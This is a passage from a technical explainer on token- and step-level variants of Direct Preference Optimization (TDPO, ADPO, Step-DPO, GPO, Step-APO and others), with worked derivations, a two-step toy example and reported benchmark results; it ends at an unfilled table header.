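### Adding up the tokens

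When we add the identity over a run of tokens, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Over a whole answer of $T$ tokens, only the first and last soft values could remain, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

Since $s_0$ is the prompt, two answers to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$. This term cancels when one answer's total reward is subtracted from the other's, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did before, and the ordinary DPO loss follows.

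For a segment that runs from position $m$ to position $n$, before the end of the answer, the last soft value is not zero:

$$\sum_{t=m}^{n-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=m}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_m).$$

Two segments that continue the same prefix share $V^*(s_m)$, but they end in different places. Write $R$ for the partial return. The difference between the two sums of log-ratios is then

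$$\big[R^w + V^*(s_n^w)\big] - \big[R^l + V^*(s_n^l)\big].$$

DPO on segments leads to the optimal policy only if the labels follow Bradley–Terry with a score equal to the reward so far plus the soft value of the position reached. Labels that reflect only what happened inside the segment lead to a different policy, however many we collect. The theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, that DPO can represent any token-level reward, therefore requires both answers to start from the same state and run to the end. If two segments start from different prefixes, $V^*(s_m)$ does not cancel, so the labels have to compare regret.

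### A tree with two steps

A small constructed example shows the size of these effects. A model solves a problem in two steps. The first step is A or B, and the reference model produces each with probability 0.5. The second step completes the answer, and the reference model completes it correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B. The reward, given at the end, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

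Take β = 0.5. The exponential factor is $e^{1/0.5} = 7.389$ for a correct answer and $e^0 = 1$ for a wrong one. The soft values after the first step are

$$V^*(A) = 0.5 \log(0.8 \times 7.389 + 0.2 \times 1) = 0.5 \log 6.111 = 0.905,$$

$$V^*(B) = 0.5 \log(0.3 \times 7.389 + 0.7 \times 1) = 0.5 \log 2.917 = 0.535.$$

The first step itself earns nothing, so the factor for A is $e^{0.905/0.5}$, which is 6.111 again, and the factor for B is 2.917. The soft value of the prompt and the optimal probabilities follow:

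$$V^*(s_0) = 0.5 \log(0.5 \times 6.111 + 0.5 \times 2.917) = 0.5 \log 4.514 = 0.754,$$

$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 6.111}{4.514} = 0.677, \qquad \pi^*(B) = \frac{0.5 \times 2.917}{4.514} = 0.323.$$

As a check on the identity, β times A's log-ratio is $0.5 \log(0.677/0.5) = 0.151$, which is also $0.905 - 0.754$. For B, both calculations give −0.218 apart from rounding. The labels that match this policy favour A with probability

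$$\sigma\big(V^*(A) - V^*(B)\big) = \sigma(0.905 - 0.535) = \sigma(0.370) = 0.591.$$

A is far more likely than B to lead to a correct answer, yet labellers must prefer A only 59% of the time for the segment loss to give it a probability of 0.677. If they prefer A more often than that, the loss pushes its probability above 0.677, and if they always prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero. If they count only the reward so far, which is zero for both steps, they choose each step half the time and the policy learns nothing. The 59% figure also holds only for this β, because the soft values depend on β.

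The next table gives β times the log-ratio for each step of the four possible answers. Rounding affects some last digits.

| Answer | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.246 |
| A, then wrong | 0.151 | −0.905 | −0.754 |
| B, then correct | −0.218 | 0.465 | 0.246 |
| B, then wrong | −0.218 | −0.535 | −0.754 |

The two correct answers have the same total log-ratio because they earn the same reward. The totals for correct and wrong answers differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do. Within the answers, steps A and B have different log-ratios, although neither step earns any reward. A correct finish has a larger log-ratio after B than after A because it was less likely after B.

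We can't tell from the log-ratios which step earned the reward. Suppose A earned 0.3 immediately and every ending after A earned 0.3 less. The soft value after A would fall from 0.905 to 0.605, but the sum of reward and soft value would stay at 0.905, and the table's first column would not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ by such a transfer between earlier and later tokens lead to the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences between complete answers. A token's log-ratio is therefore a poor guide to its reward, though it indicates the token's advantage well if training has come close to the optimum.

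### Do trained models assign credit this way?

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on preferences between complete summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone has received a job offer of 38k and wonders whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k and a "management position" in place of an entry-level one. They then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false tokens in both errors stood out, even though the second error came after the first, and the other tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary.

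The paper gives a few more examples of this kind but reports no error rate, and its conclusion describes the evidence of credit assignment as qualitative and early. Planted facts that contradict the post are probably easier to locate than a bad decision in a long proof, where every sentence may be true.

Their other experiment tested a prediction about search. By the identity, the rewards of a partial answer, β times its log-probability under the reference model, and the soft value at its end add up to β times its log-probability under the optimal policy, plus $V^*(s_0)$. (The paper prints the constant with a minus sign, which makes no difference to the search.) The most probable continuation under a perfectly trained DPO model therefore also has the highest total, so a search needs no separate value network.

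They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. The gain is consistent with the theory but could have another cause, because beam search can also help language models that have had no preference training, and the reported comparison covers only DPO models.

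Later methods use token log-ratios, for example, to choose which tokens to train on. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small model with DPO and score every token in a larger dataset by that model's log-ratio. They then train the target model on only 30% of the tokens, the highest-scoring ones in preferred answers and the lowest-scoring ones in rejected answers. This beat the methods they compared it with, and the small model could guide one up to 16.8 times its size. The score is an advantage by the identity, though Yang and colleagues call it a token-level reward. An advantage is arguably the better quantity for finding tokens that matter.

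The distinction matters more for *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026), which keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty on tokens of the rejected answer whose log-ratios are unusually high, on the theory that the policy has become too confident in poor text. Ji and Wan report a relative gain of 10.6% over DPO in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions. In the tree, though, the answer "A, then wrong" would be rejected in favour of a correct one, and its first step has a positive log-ratio because A is the better step. A penalty on high log-ratios in rejected answers can therefore lower the probability of good steps that precede a mistake.

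### Token-level DPO and its KL term

Within a single prefix, the average log-ratio over the reference model's own choices is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes preferred answers less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own choices, and their average log-ratio has to fall as the policy moves away. In the researchers' runs, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected answers fell after such fine-tuning. Without it, those of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

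This formula uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's outputs, whereas DPO's objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's. Forward KL grows quickly when the policy gives very little probability to an output that the reference produces often, so penalising it tends to preserve variety. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds it to the loss at every token.

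They reach it by changing the objective so that, at each prefix, the policy maximises the expected advantage under the reference model, minus β times the reverse KL. The advantage is how much better a token is than the reference model's average choice when the reference model generates the rest of the answer. The soft value instead assumes that an optimised policy generates the rest.

In the tree, the reference completes the answer correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B, so those numbers replace 0.905 and 0.535. The optimum of the token-by-token objective therefore chooses A with probability $e^{0.8/0.5}/(e^{0.8/0.5}+e^{0.3/0.5}) = 0.731$. It reaches a correct answer slightly more often than DPO's optimum (91.2% compared with 90.0%), but it moves further from the reference, so its reward after the penalty is slightly lower (0.750 compared with 0.754).

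Each prefix still has an unknown normalising constant, and the constants differ between two answers. Subtracting the reference's average log-ratio at the prefix removes them, because the constant is the same for every token there. By the formula above, subtracting that average means adding the forward KL. Let $D(y)$ be the sum of the forward KL over all the prefixes of answer $y$, and let $\Delta$ be the margin between the two answers. The first version of the loss, TDPO₁, is

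$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \Delta - \beta\big[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The derivation assumes that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. This doesn't restrict the reward an answer can have, since all of it can be assigned to the last token. The labels are still preferences between complete answers, so the method's name refers to how it regularises the policy, not to any new information about individual tokens.

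For the two answers about the pens, the margin is 7.0 and β = 0.1, so DPO applies σ to 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.7. If $D$ is 2.0 for the preferred answer and 5.0 for the rejected one, TDPO₁ subtracts 0.1 × (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.3 and applies σ to 0.4 instead. This raises the loss from 0.403 to 0.513, and reducing the drift along the rejected answer would lower it.

It can also increase the drift along the preferred answer, since $D(y_w)$ enters with the opposite sign, but this is less desirable. Zeng and colleagues block this in a second version, TDPO₂, by treating $D(y_w)$ as a constant when they compute the gradient. They also multiply the bracket by α, usually 0.5. These changes are sensible, but the resulting loss no longer exactly matches the preference model they started from.

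On a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, both versions achieved more reward than DPO for the same divergence from the reference. Values of α from 1 upwards made the reward harder to improve. The researchers then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured accuracy relative to the preferred responses in the test set and diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses. For comparison, they included f-DPO, an earlier variant that replaces the reverse KL in DPO's objective with the forward KL:

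| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Every method with a forward KL has much higher entropy than DPO, including f-DPO, which has the lowest accuracy, so the diversity probably comes from the forward KL. TDPO₁, the version that follows from the theory, gains less than a point of accuracy over DPO, and nearly all of the eight-point gain appears only after the two practical changes. TDPO₂ also won more often than DPO and PPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. These results support using the modified loss to control drift, but they are weak evidence for the token-level preference model behind it.

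### Autoregressive DPO: one comparison per position

TDPO leaves the Bradley–Terry model at the level of complete answers. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change that part. They give every prefix its own reward and assume that the probability of preferring an answer is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each position. Cut both answers into $m$ pieces, and let $d_i$ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer's $i$th piece minus that of the rejected answer's $i$th piece. The two losses for one pair are

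$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^m d_i\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^m \log \sigma(\beta d_i).$$

Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) moves the sum over pieces of the answer outside the logarithm. With a single piece, it is ordinary DPO, and in the finest version each token is its own piece.

This assumption is strong because a rater gives one label for the pair, but the loss counts it as $m$ separate wins, one for each piece of the preferred answer over the piece in the same position in the rejected answer. In the pens example, "Twelve pens make four packs of three" would have to beat "Three goes into twelve four times", although both are true. The product also isn't a proper probability for a single choice. With two pieces and no difference between the answers, each answer has a 1/4 probability of winning both comparisons. The remaining probability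 of 1/2 is for split results, which never occur in data with one label per pair.

In ADPO, the normalising constants cancel at the first position but usually not at later ones. The reward of a prefix equals β times the log-ratio of its last token plus β log $Z(x, y_{<i})$, and $Z$ depends on all the text before that token. Oi and colleagues remove the constants by shifting the reward at each prefix until the constant is zero, and they treat the original and shifted rewards as equivalent. The two rewards give the same next-token probabilities, but they predict different labels whenever the prefixes differ. The loss is therefore correct for labels that follow the shifted reward, but not for labels that follow an arbitrary reward on prefixes.

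The ADPO paper also states that ADPO preserves the optimal solution of the KL-penalised objective. Whether it does depends on how we divide an answer's reward among its prefixes. If we assign all the reward in the tree to the second step, ADPO's formula for the first step gives A and B 0.5 each, while the optimum gives A 0.677. ADPO reaches 0.677 only if the first step's reward includes its soft value (0.905 for A and 0.535 for B) and the second step's reward is the remainder. The paper's proof adds up the prefix rewards and normalises once over complete answers, but the distribution in the loss is normalised at every prefix.

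None of this prevents the loss from working in practice. Oi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K problems, with 256 pieces per answer, and also tried three values of β on the GSM8K test:

| Model | DPO, β = 1 | ADPO, β = 1 | DPO, best of three β | ADPO, best of three β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.37 | 68.08 | 64.37 | 68.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.03 | 78.32 | 77.71 | 78.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.96 | 88.10 | 87.87 | 88.70 |
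| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 67.78 | 69.98 | 67.78 | 70.05 |

The standard deviation over three training runs was below 0.3 points for both methods, so the gains are unlikely to come from lucky runs. On 500 problems from MATH, ADPO gained between 1.4 and 3 points, which is 7 to 15 problems. In all eight comparisons, the same change also improved cDPO, a method that weights the tokens most responsible for an error.

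Dividing answers into smaller pieces generally gave better results. Cutting each answer in half changed little and slightly lowered two models' GSM8K scores, while using 128 or more pieces beat DPO for every model on both tests. Training time rose by at most 5.7%. However, the average length of Gemma's answers to the MATH problems grew from 895 to 2,192, while its score rose by 1.4 points.

ADPO's advantage may come mostly from continuing to train on pairs that DPO has nearly stopped learning from, rather than from how it assigns credit. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, and the two losses have identical gradients. The gradients diverge because DPO weakens the update for the entire pair once the total margin is large. Suppose β is 1 and a margin of 7.0 is spread evenly over 100 pieces. DPO multiplies the update by σ(−7.0), or about 0.001, so training on this pair practically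 stops. ADPO multiplies each piece's update by σ(−0.07), or about 0.48, so training continues at almost full strength. The paper's training curves fit this explanation, since finer pieces produce a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers.

If so, a smaller β might give DPO some of the same benefit, because it also makes updates fade later. For Gemma and Qwen, DPO did best at the smallest value in the study, 0.5, which is five times the default in the original DPO paper. ADPO's lead might shrink at lower values, or it might persist because ADPO could improve too, since three of the four models trained with it also did best at 0.5.

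In a test on general instructions with Llama 3 8B, ADPO won 45.8% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, won 44.7%. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so only ADPO's lead over DPO is clear.

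## Reasoning steps compared after the same correct prefix

Autoregressive DPO compares pieces from the same position in two different answers, so the text before them usually differs and the normalising constants do not cancel. We can avoid this problem by writing two possible next steps for the same unfinished solution and comparing only those steps. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematical problems in *Step-DPO*, to stop penalising the correct steps that come before an error.

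### The loss on one next step

Let $y_k$ now stand for a whole reasoning step, usually a sentence or a few lines of working, and $y_{<k}$ for the steps before it. Each training example has a problem $x$, a correct start $y_{<k}$, a correct next step $y_k^w$ and a faulty one $y_k^l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k^w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^w \mid x, y_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k^l \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^l \mid x, y_{<k})}\Big)\Big].$$

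This is the original DPO loss with the shared steps added to the prompt, so the normalising constant cancels.

In the pens example, the shared prefix is "Three goes into twelve four times. Each group of three costs £2." The rejected step is "Four times two is six, so the pens cost £6", and the preferred step could be "Four times two is eight, so the pens cost £8". Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred step by 0.3 and lowered that of the rejected step by 0.7, giving a margin of 1.0. Lai and colleagues use β = 0.4 for all but their 72-billion-parameter models, and at that value the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513. The loss does not penalise the two true sentences in the prefix.

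As the token-level derivation showed, this loss gives the optimal policy only if the labels reflect the soft value after each step as well as any reward within it. Labelling a step correct or faulty partly reflects that value, since a solution containing a mistake rarely reaches the right answer, but it doesn't measure how much the mistake lowers the value.

### Finding the first error

Lai and colleagues build their pairs in three stages. First, the model solves problems with known answers, numbering its steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. Next, a person or GPT-4 checks each solution from the beginning and marks the first faulty step. That step becomes the rejected one, and everything before it becomes the shared prefix. Finally, the model continues several times from the prefix, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes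 the preferred step.

A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, so a person or GPT-4 may also check the preferred steps. Neither has to write any mathematics, so the labelling takes little work. The resulting dataset has about 10,000 pairs.

Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 write the corrected steps. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that solved 54.8% of the MATH test problems, training on GPT-4's corrections raised the score to 55.1%, and training on the model's own steps raised it to 55.8%. They explain that steps from another writer have a low probability under the reference model, and that it is hard to train the policy to make them more likely. A second cause may be that, when GPT-4 writes only the preferred steps, training can lower the loss by favouring GPT-4's style without improving the arithmetic. The difference between the two sources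 of steps is 35 problems out of 5,000 on a single model, which is modest evidence for the recommendation to use the model's own steps, though later work often follows it.

### The 2024 results and a retest

The best-known result is for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model that its developers had already trained on preferences. Step-DPO raised its score from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH and from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues measured these baselines with their own prompt. The model's published MATH score was 59.7%, so the change of evaluation raised the score by far more (9.7 points) than the training did (1.4 points). According to the paper's abstract, the trained model surpassed GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3 Opus scored higher on GSM8K, with 95.0%.

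These scores are now out of date. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives a MATH score of 83.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct before any stepwise training, although that model has about a tenth as many parameters.

With 5,000 training pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on MATH after whole-answer DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter version started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. Larger models generally gained more, which Lai and colleagues attribute to ability that supervised training had not brought out. Doubling the training pairs to 10,000 added 0.6 points for the larger model and nothing for the smaller one.

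Results on competition problems were mixed. Qwen2-72B-Instruct gained 3.1 points on Odyssey-MATH but solved four of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), down from five.

The 2026 self-correction paper retested Step-DPO on seven models, using the original 10,000 pairs. Nine of the fourteen score changes on MATH and GSM8K were smaller than one point, and the largest was 1.4. However, the test was unfavourable to Step-DPO because some of the models, such as Qwen3-8B, did not exist when Lai and colleagues collected the pairs, so these models learned from steps that other models had written.

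### Rollouts instead of a judge

Rollouts can replace a person or GPT-4 for finding errors. The model writes several candidate steps from a shared prefix, then continues each one to a final answer several times. A program counts how often the final answer is right. A candidate with a high success rate becomes the preferred step, and one with a low success rate becomes the rejected step. The only outside information needed is the correct final answer to each problem.

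Success rates can also identify steps that are true but do not help solve the problem. A judge who marks only the first error would never reject such steps. But a faulty step can have a high success rate in rollouts if the model usually notices the fault later, or if a wrong method happens to give the right number.

Labels are noisy when they are estimated from few rollouts. If two steps have true success rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and each gets four rollouts, the worse step has the higher count about 3% of the time, and the two tie about 9% of the time. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the worse step has the higher count about 26% of the time, or 35% when ties are excluded, compared with 50% for guessing.

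Researchers therefore discard close pairs. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, use eight rollouts and keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, so one rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other. This excludes a pair with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The filter is less effective for hard problems, where small counts produce large ratios. If two steps both succeed 10% of the time, plain counts from eight rollouts would still differ enough to pass the filter about 64% of the time.

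Xiong and colleagues reduce the computation needed for rollouts with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a learned estimate of success to weight unfinished continuations. For some tasks, they also use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the continuations. This can work because the labels depend only on which of two steps is better, and a small model may rank them correctly even if it solves fewer problems.

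### What policy do rollout labels produce?

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about step labels based on success rates. The paper measures each step by its advantage under the reference model, $A^{\text{ref}}$, as token-level DPO does for tokens. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this advantage is the change that the step makes to the success rate.

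The theorem assumes that the reference model writes the shared prefix and both candidate steps. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with $A^{\text{ref}}$ as the score, and the result describes the exact optimum, as unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy would give. Under these conditions, DPO on single steps has the same solution as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\; e^{A^{\text{ref}}(x,\,y_{<k};\,y_k)/\beta}\Big].$$

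This objective trains the policy to imitate the reference model's own steps, but gives more weight to steps that improve the chance of success. For a fixed prefix, the probabilities that maximise a weighted sum of their logarithms are proportional to the weights, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{A^{\text{ref}}/\beta}$. This is also DPO's closed-form optimum when the advantage is used as the reward.

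On the tree with first steps A and B, the success rates of 0.8 and 0.3 average 0.55, so the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. Only the difference between the two scores affects the policy, so using the success rates as Bradley–Terry scores instead of the advantages gives the same policy. At β = 0.5, this policy chooses A with probability 0.731, the same probability as under the token-level DPO objective. The optimal policy for whole answers chooses A with probability 0.677.

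The two figures differ because the rollouts use the reference model to finish the answer, but training improves the second step too. Under the optimal policy, the chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.967 after A and from 0.3 to 0.760 after B. Taking step B is therefore a much less serious mistake for the optimal policy than for the reference model. Recovering from B requires a larger KL penalty, but even with that penalty included, the soft values differ by 0.370, compared with 0.5 for the reference model's success rates.

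The gap grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, labels based on success rates lead to a probability of 0.993 for A, while the optimum for whole answers is 0.727. Choosing A nearly always is hardly a failure for a developer who wants only correct answers, but the policy is now much further from the reference than the optimum is, and it rarely takes a route that it could have learned to complete.

The same rollouts could supply the correct scores. In text generation, where adding a step has only one possible result, the soft value of a prefix $s$ is

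$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward from that point on. The expectation runs over continuations by the reference model, so we need only average $e^{R/\beta}$ instead of $R$. With a success rate of $p$, this is $\beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$, the calculation already used for the tree. The logarithmic score in Xiong and colleagues' filter comes very close to this when β is small. At β = 0.1, β times the difference in log success rates is 0.098, and so is the difference in soft values.

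However, they use the score only to select pairs, and then always label the step with the higher estimate as preferred. These fixed labels do not follow Bradley–Terry with either set of scores, so in practice the policy may not settle at either 0.731 or 0.677.

### GPO: choosing where to resume

The theorem concerns pairs of single steps, but Yu and colleagues' Guided Pivotal Optimization (GPO) trains on pairs of continuations that run to the end of the solution. GPO divides a solution into steps at the line breaks and estimates the success rate after each step with four rollouts. The step with the largest advantage is the critical step. The model then writes two continuations from that step, one reaching a right answer and the other a wrong one, and ordinary DPO compares the two solutions.

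GPO compares two complete solutions to the same problem, so it meets the conditions of the original DPO derivation and avoids the gap between 0.731 and 0.677. However, its labels are coarser than Step-DPO's, because a rejected continuation may contain several good steps before its mistake.

Resuming after the most helpful step instead of at the first mistake is reasonable because a pair needs both a success and a failure, and the model may produce both from that point. In Yu and colleagues' example, the critical step was the only one from which the model could still reach the right answer.

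To check whether the choice of step mattered, Yu and colleagues also resumed from random steps. With PPO as the training algorithm, resuming from critical steps gave a score of 87.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Resuming from random steps gave 79.9%, only 0.3 points more than ordinary PPO. They also asked 50 students to pick the most critical step in each of five solutions from four options, three of them random. Depending on the solution, between 44% and 88% chose GPO's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

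The main experiments fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. GPO raised DPO's score from 82.4% to 86.8% on MATH-500 and from 20.0% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, which is two more problems out of 30. GPO did better than the ordinary version of each of five training algorithms on all seven tests, for a total of 35 comparisons.

In this study, though, the untrained model scores only 71.6% on MATH-500, while Xiong and colleagues quote an official figure of 92.8% for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. Yu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, whereas the official protocol uses sampling, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the gains may therefore come from adapting to this way of generating answers rather than from better mathematics, although that would not explain why critical steps work better than random ones.

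### Step-APO: adding the size of the advantage to the loss

Rollouts and search estimate how much better one step is than another, which a preference label leaves out. In *CPL* (Critical Plan Step Learning, unrelated to the robot method with the same initials), Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) include this estimated difference in the loss. Their pairs come from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions, extends promising or little-explored branches, and uses the result of each finished branch to update the values of the steps leading to it. Branches from the same point share a prefix, so the tree contains many pairs of steps to compare.

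In this tree, the steps are parts of a plan, such as which theorem to apply, and only the last step writes out the solution. Wang and colleagues expected plans to transfer to other subjects better than worked calculations. Values run from −1 for a wrong solution to 1 for a correct one, and a second network estimates the values of unfinished branches. Any plan step with a positive value forms a pair with any sibling with a negative value.

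Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the preferred step minus that of the rejected step, and let $V^w$ and $V^l$ be the values after the two steps. The loss of Step-level Advantage Preference Optimization (Step-APO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \Delta - \big[V^w - V^l\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Subtracting the value gap gives pairs with large gaps larger updates for longer. At the start of training, when $\Delta$ is zero, Step-DPO multiplies every pair's update by 0.5. The value gap for plan steps averaged between 0.6 and 0.8. For a pair with a gap of 0.7, Step-APO starts with a factor of σ(0.7), or 0.668, which falls to 0.5 only when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 0.7.

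Wang and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that labels depend only on the reward earned within the step. If that were true, the loss would be correct. In the tree, such labels would split evenly between A and B, and the loss, with the soft values used for $V^w$ and $V^l$, would give A its optimal probability of 0.677.

But the search labels steps by their values, so the value gap affects training twice, through the labels and through the loss. If the labels followed Bradley–Terry with the soft values as scores, Step-APO would give A a probability of 0.81. Step-APO is better seen as a way of weighting pairs than as a more exact version of DPO.

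As a weighting scheme, it did well. Wang and colleagues compared three losses on data from the first round of search, starting from DeepSeekMath-7B after supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.30 | 63.79 | 42.68 | 28.78 |
| Whole-answer DPO | 37.72 | 69.29 | 43.90 | 24.24 |
| Stepwise DPO, no values | 37.89 | 69.83 | 42.68 | 25.25 |
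| Step-APO | 40.56 | 71.06 | 48.78 | 31.31 |

HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science, and the training data covered neither subject. Comparing steps instead of whole answers improved the mathematical scores by about half a point or less. Adding the value gap, which identifies the comparisons that matter most, gave another 2.7 points on MATH. It also raised the HumanEval and GPQA scores above those of the fine-tuned model, though the GPQA test has only 198 questions.

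### Letting the model judge its own steps

Rollouts require problems with known answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model to judge its own work. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidate steps and compares them two at a time. The steps with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the one with the most wins. After a round of stepwise DPO, the improved model generates and judges the next set of pairs.

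Over three such rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematical tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, while a version that judged whole answers rose from 51.9% to 53.1%. With 72 billion parameters, the stepwise version rose from 55.9% to 60.6% and the whole-answer version fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The larger model's stepwise gain is less reliable than it looks, because about four-fifths of it comes from eight extra correct answers on the two smallest tests, and its MATH score improved by only one point.

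The model also needed outside help to learn to judge. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on roughly 4,000 judgements written by OpenAI's o1, keeping only those that agreed with a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps. The later rounds use no outside judge.

### Learning to correct a mistake

Step-DPO's pairs always follow a correct prefix, so they teach a model to avoid errors but not how to continue after making one. The algebra requires only that both steps in a pair follow the same prefix, so the prefix can contain an error. The 2026 self-correction paper uses such prefixes in Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO).

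Training starts with ordinary Step-DPO on the original 10,000 pairs. A second stage adds the faulty step to the prefix. The preferred continuation announces the mistake and then gives the correct step, while the rejected continuation is the next step of the original wrong solution. In the pens example, the prefix would end with "Four times two is six", and the model would learn to prefer "Wait, that is wrong. Four times two is eight" to carrying on with the £6. The existing data yielded 8,416 of these pairs. The variant SFS-DPO-R adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o.

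SFS-DPO beat Step-DPO in 11 of 14 comparisons on MATH and GSM8K, and the variant with explanations did so in 12. On MATH, for example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 55.7% before training, 57.1% after Step-DPO, 58.6% after SFS-DPO and 59.1% with explanations. The newer Qwen3-8B gained less than a point in total. The researchers suggest that recent models already correct themselves more often, so they have less to learn from this training.

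SFS-DPO has a second training stage that Step-DPO lacks, which may account for some of its lead. On OCW, a set of 272 university-level science problems, its scores ranged from 8.1 points above Step-DPO's for one model to 0.7 points below for another.

### Planning and execution on separate levels

Xiong and colleagues apply stepwise DPO to solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. They worry that a model writing such a solution in one stream gradually loses track of its plan. Their multi-level model therefore alternates between a planner, which writes a short description of the next step with its goal and the kind of reasoning required, and an executor, which then writes the step in full. The executor is the base language model, and the planner is the same model with a small set of added weights.

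The planner and the executor are trained on separate pairs. Each planner pair contains two descriptions that follow the same summary of the work so far, and each executor pair contains two versions of a step that follow the same description. In each round, the current model generates new pairs from about 3,000 problems, and the model from the start of the round becomes the reference. Training therefore stays close to the model's current behaviour, whereas the retest of Step-DPO used a fixed dataset that became steadily more outdated.

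### Compared with reinforcement learning on final answers

Many developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO needs no labels on steps, but final results are its only evidence of which of the thousands of tokens mattered.

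Xiong and colleagues compared the approaches after the same supervised training and with the same amount of data. These are average scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles about board games:

| Starting model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Multi-level, stepwise DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
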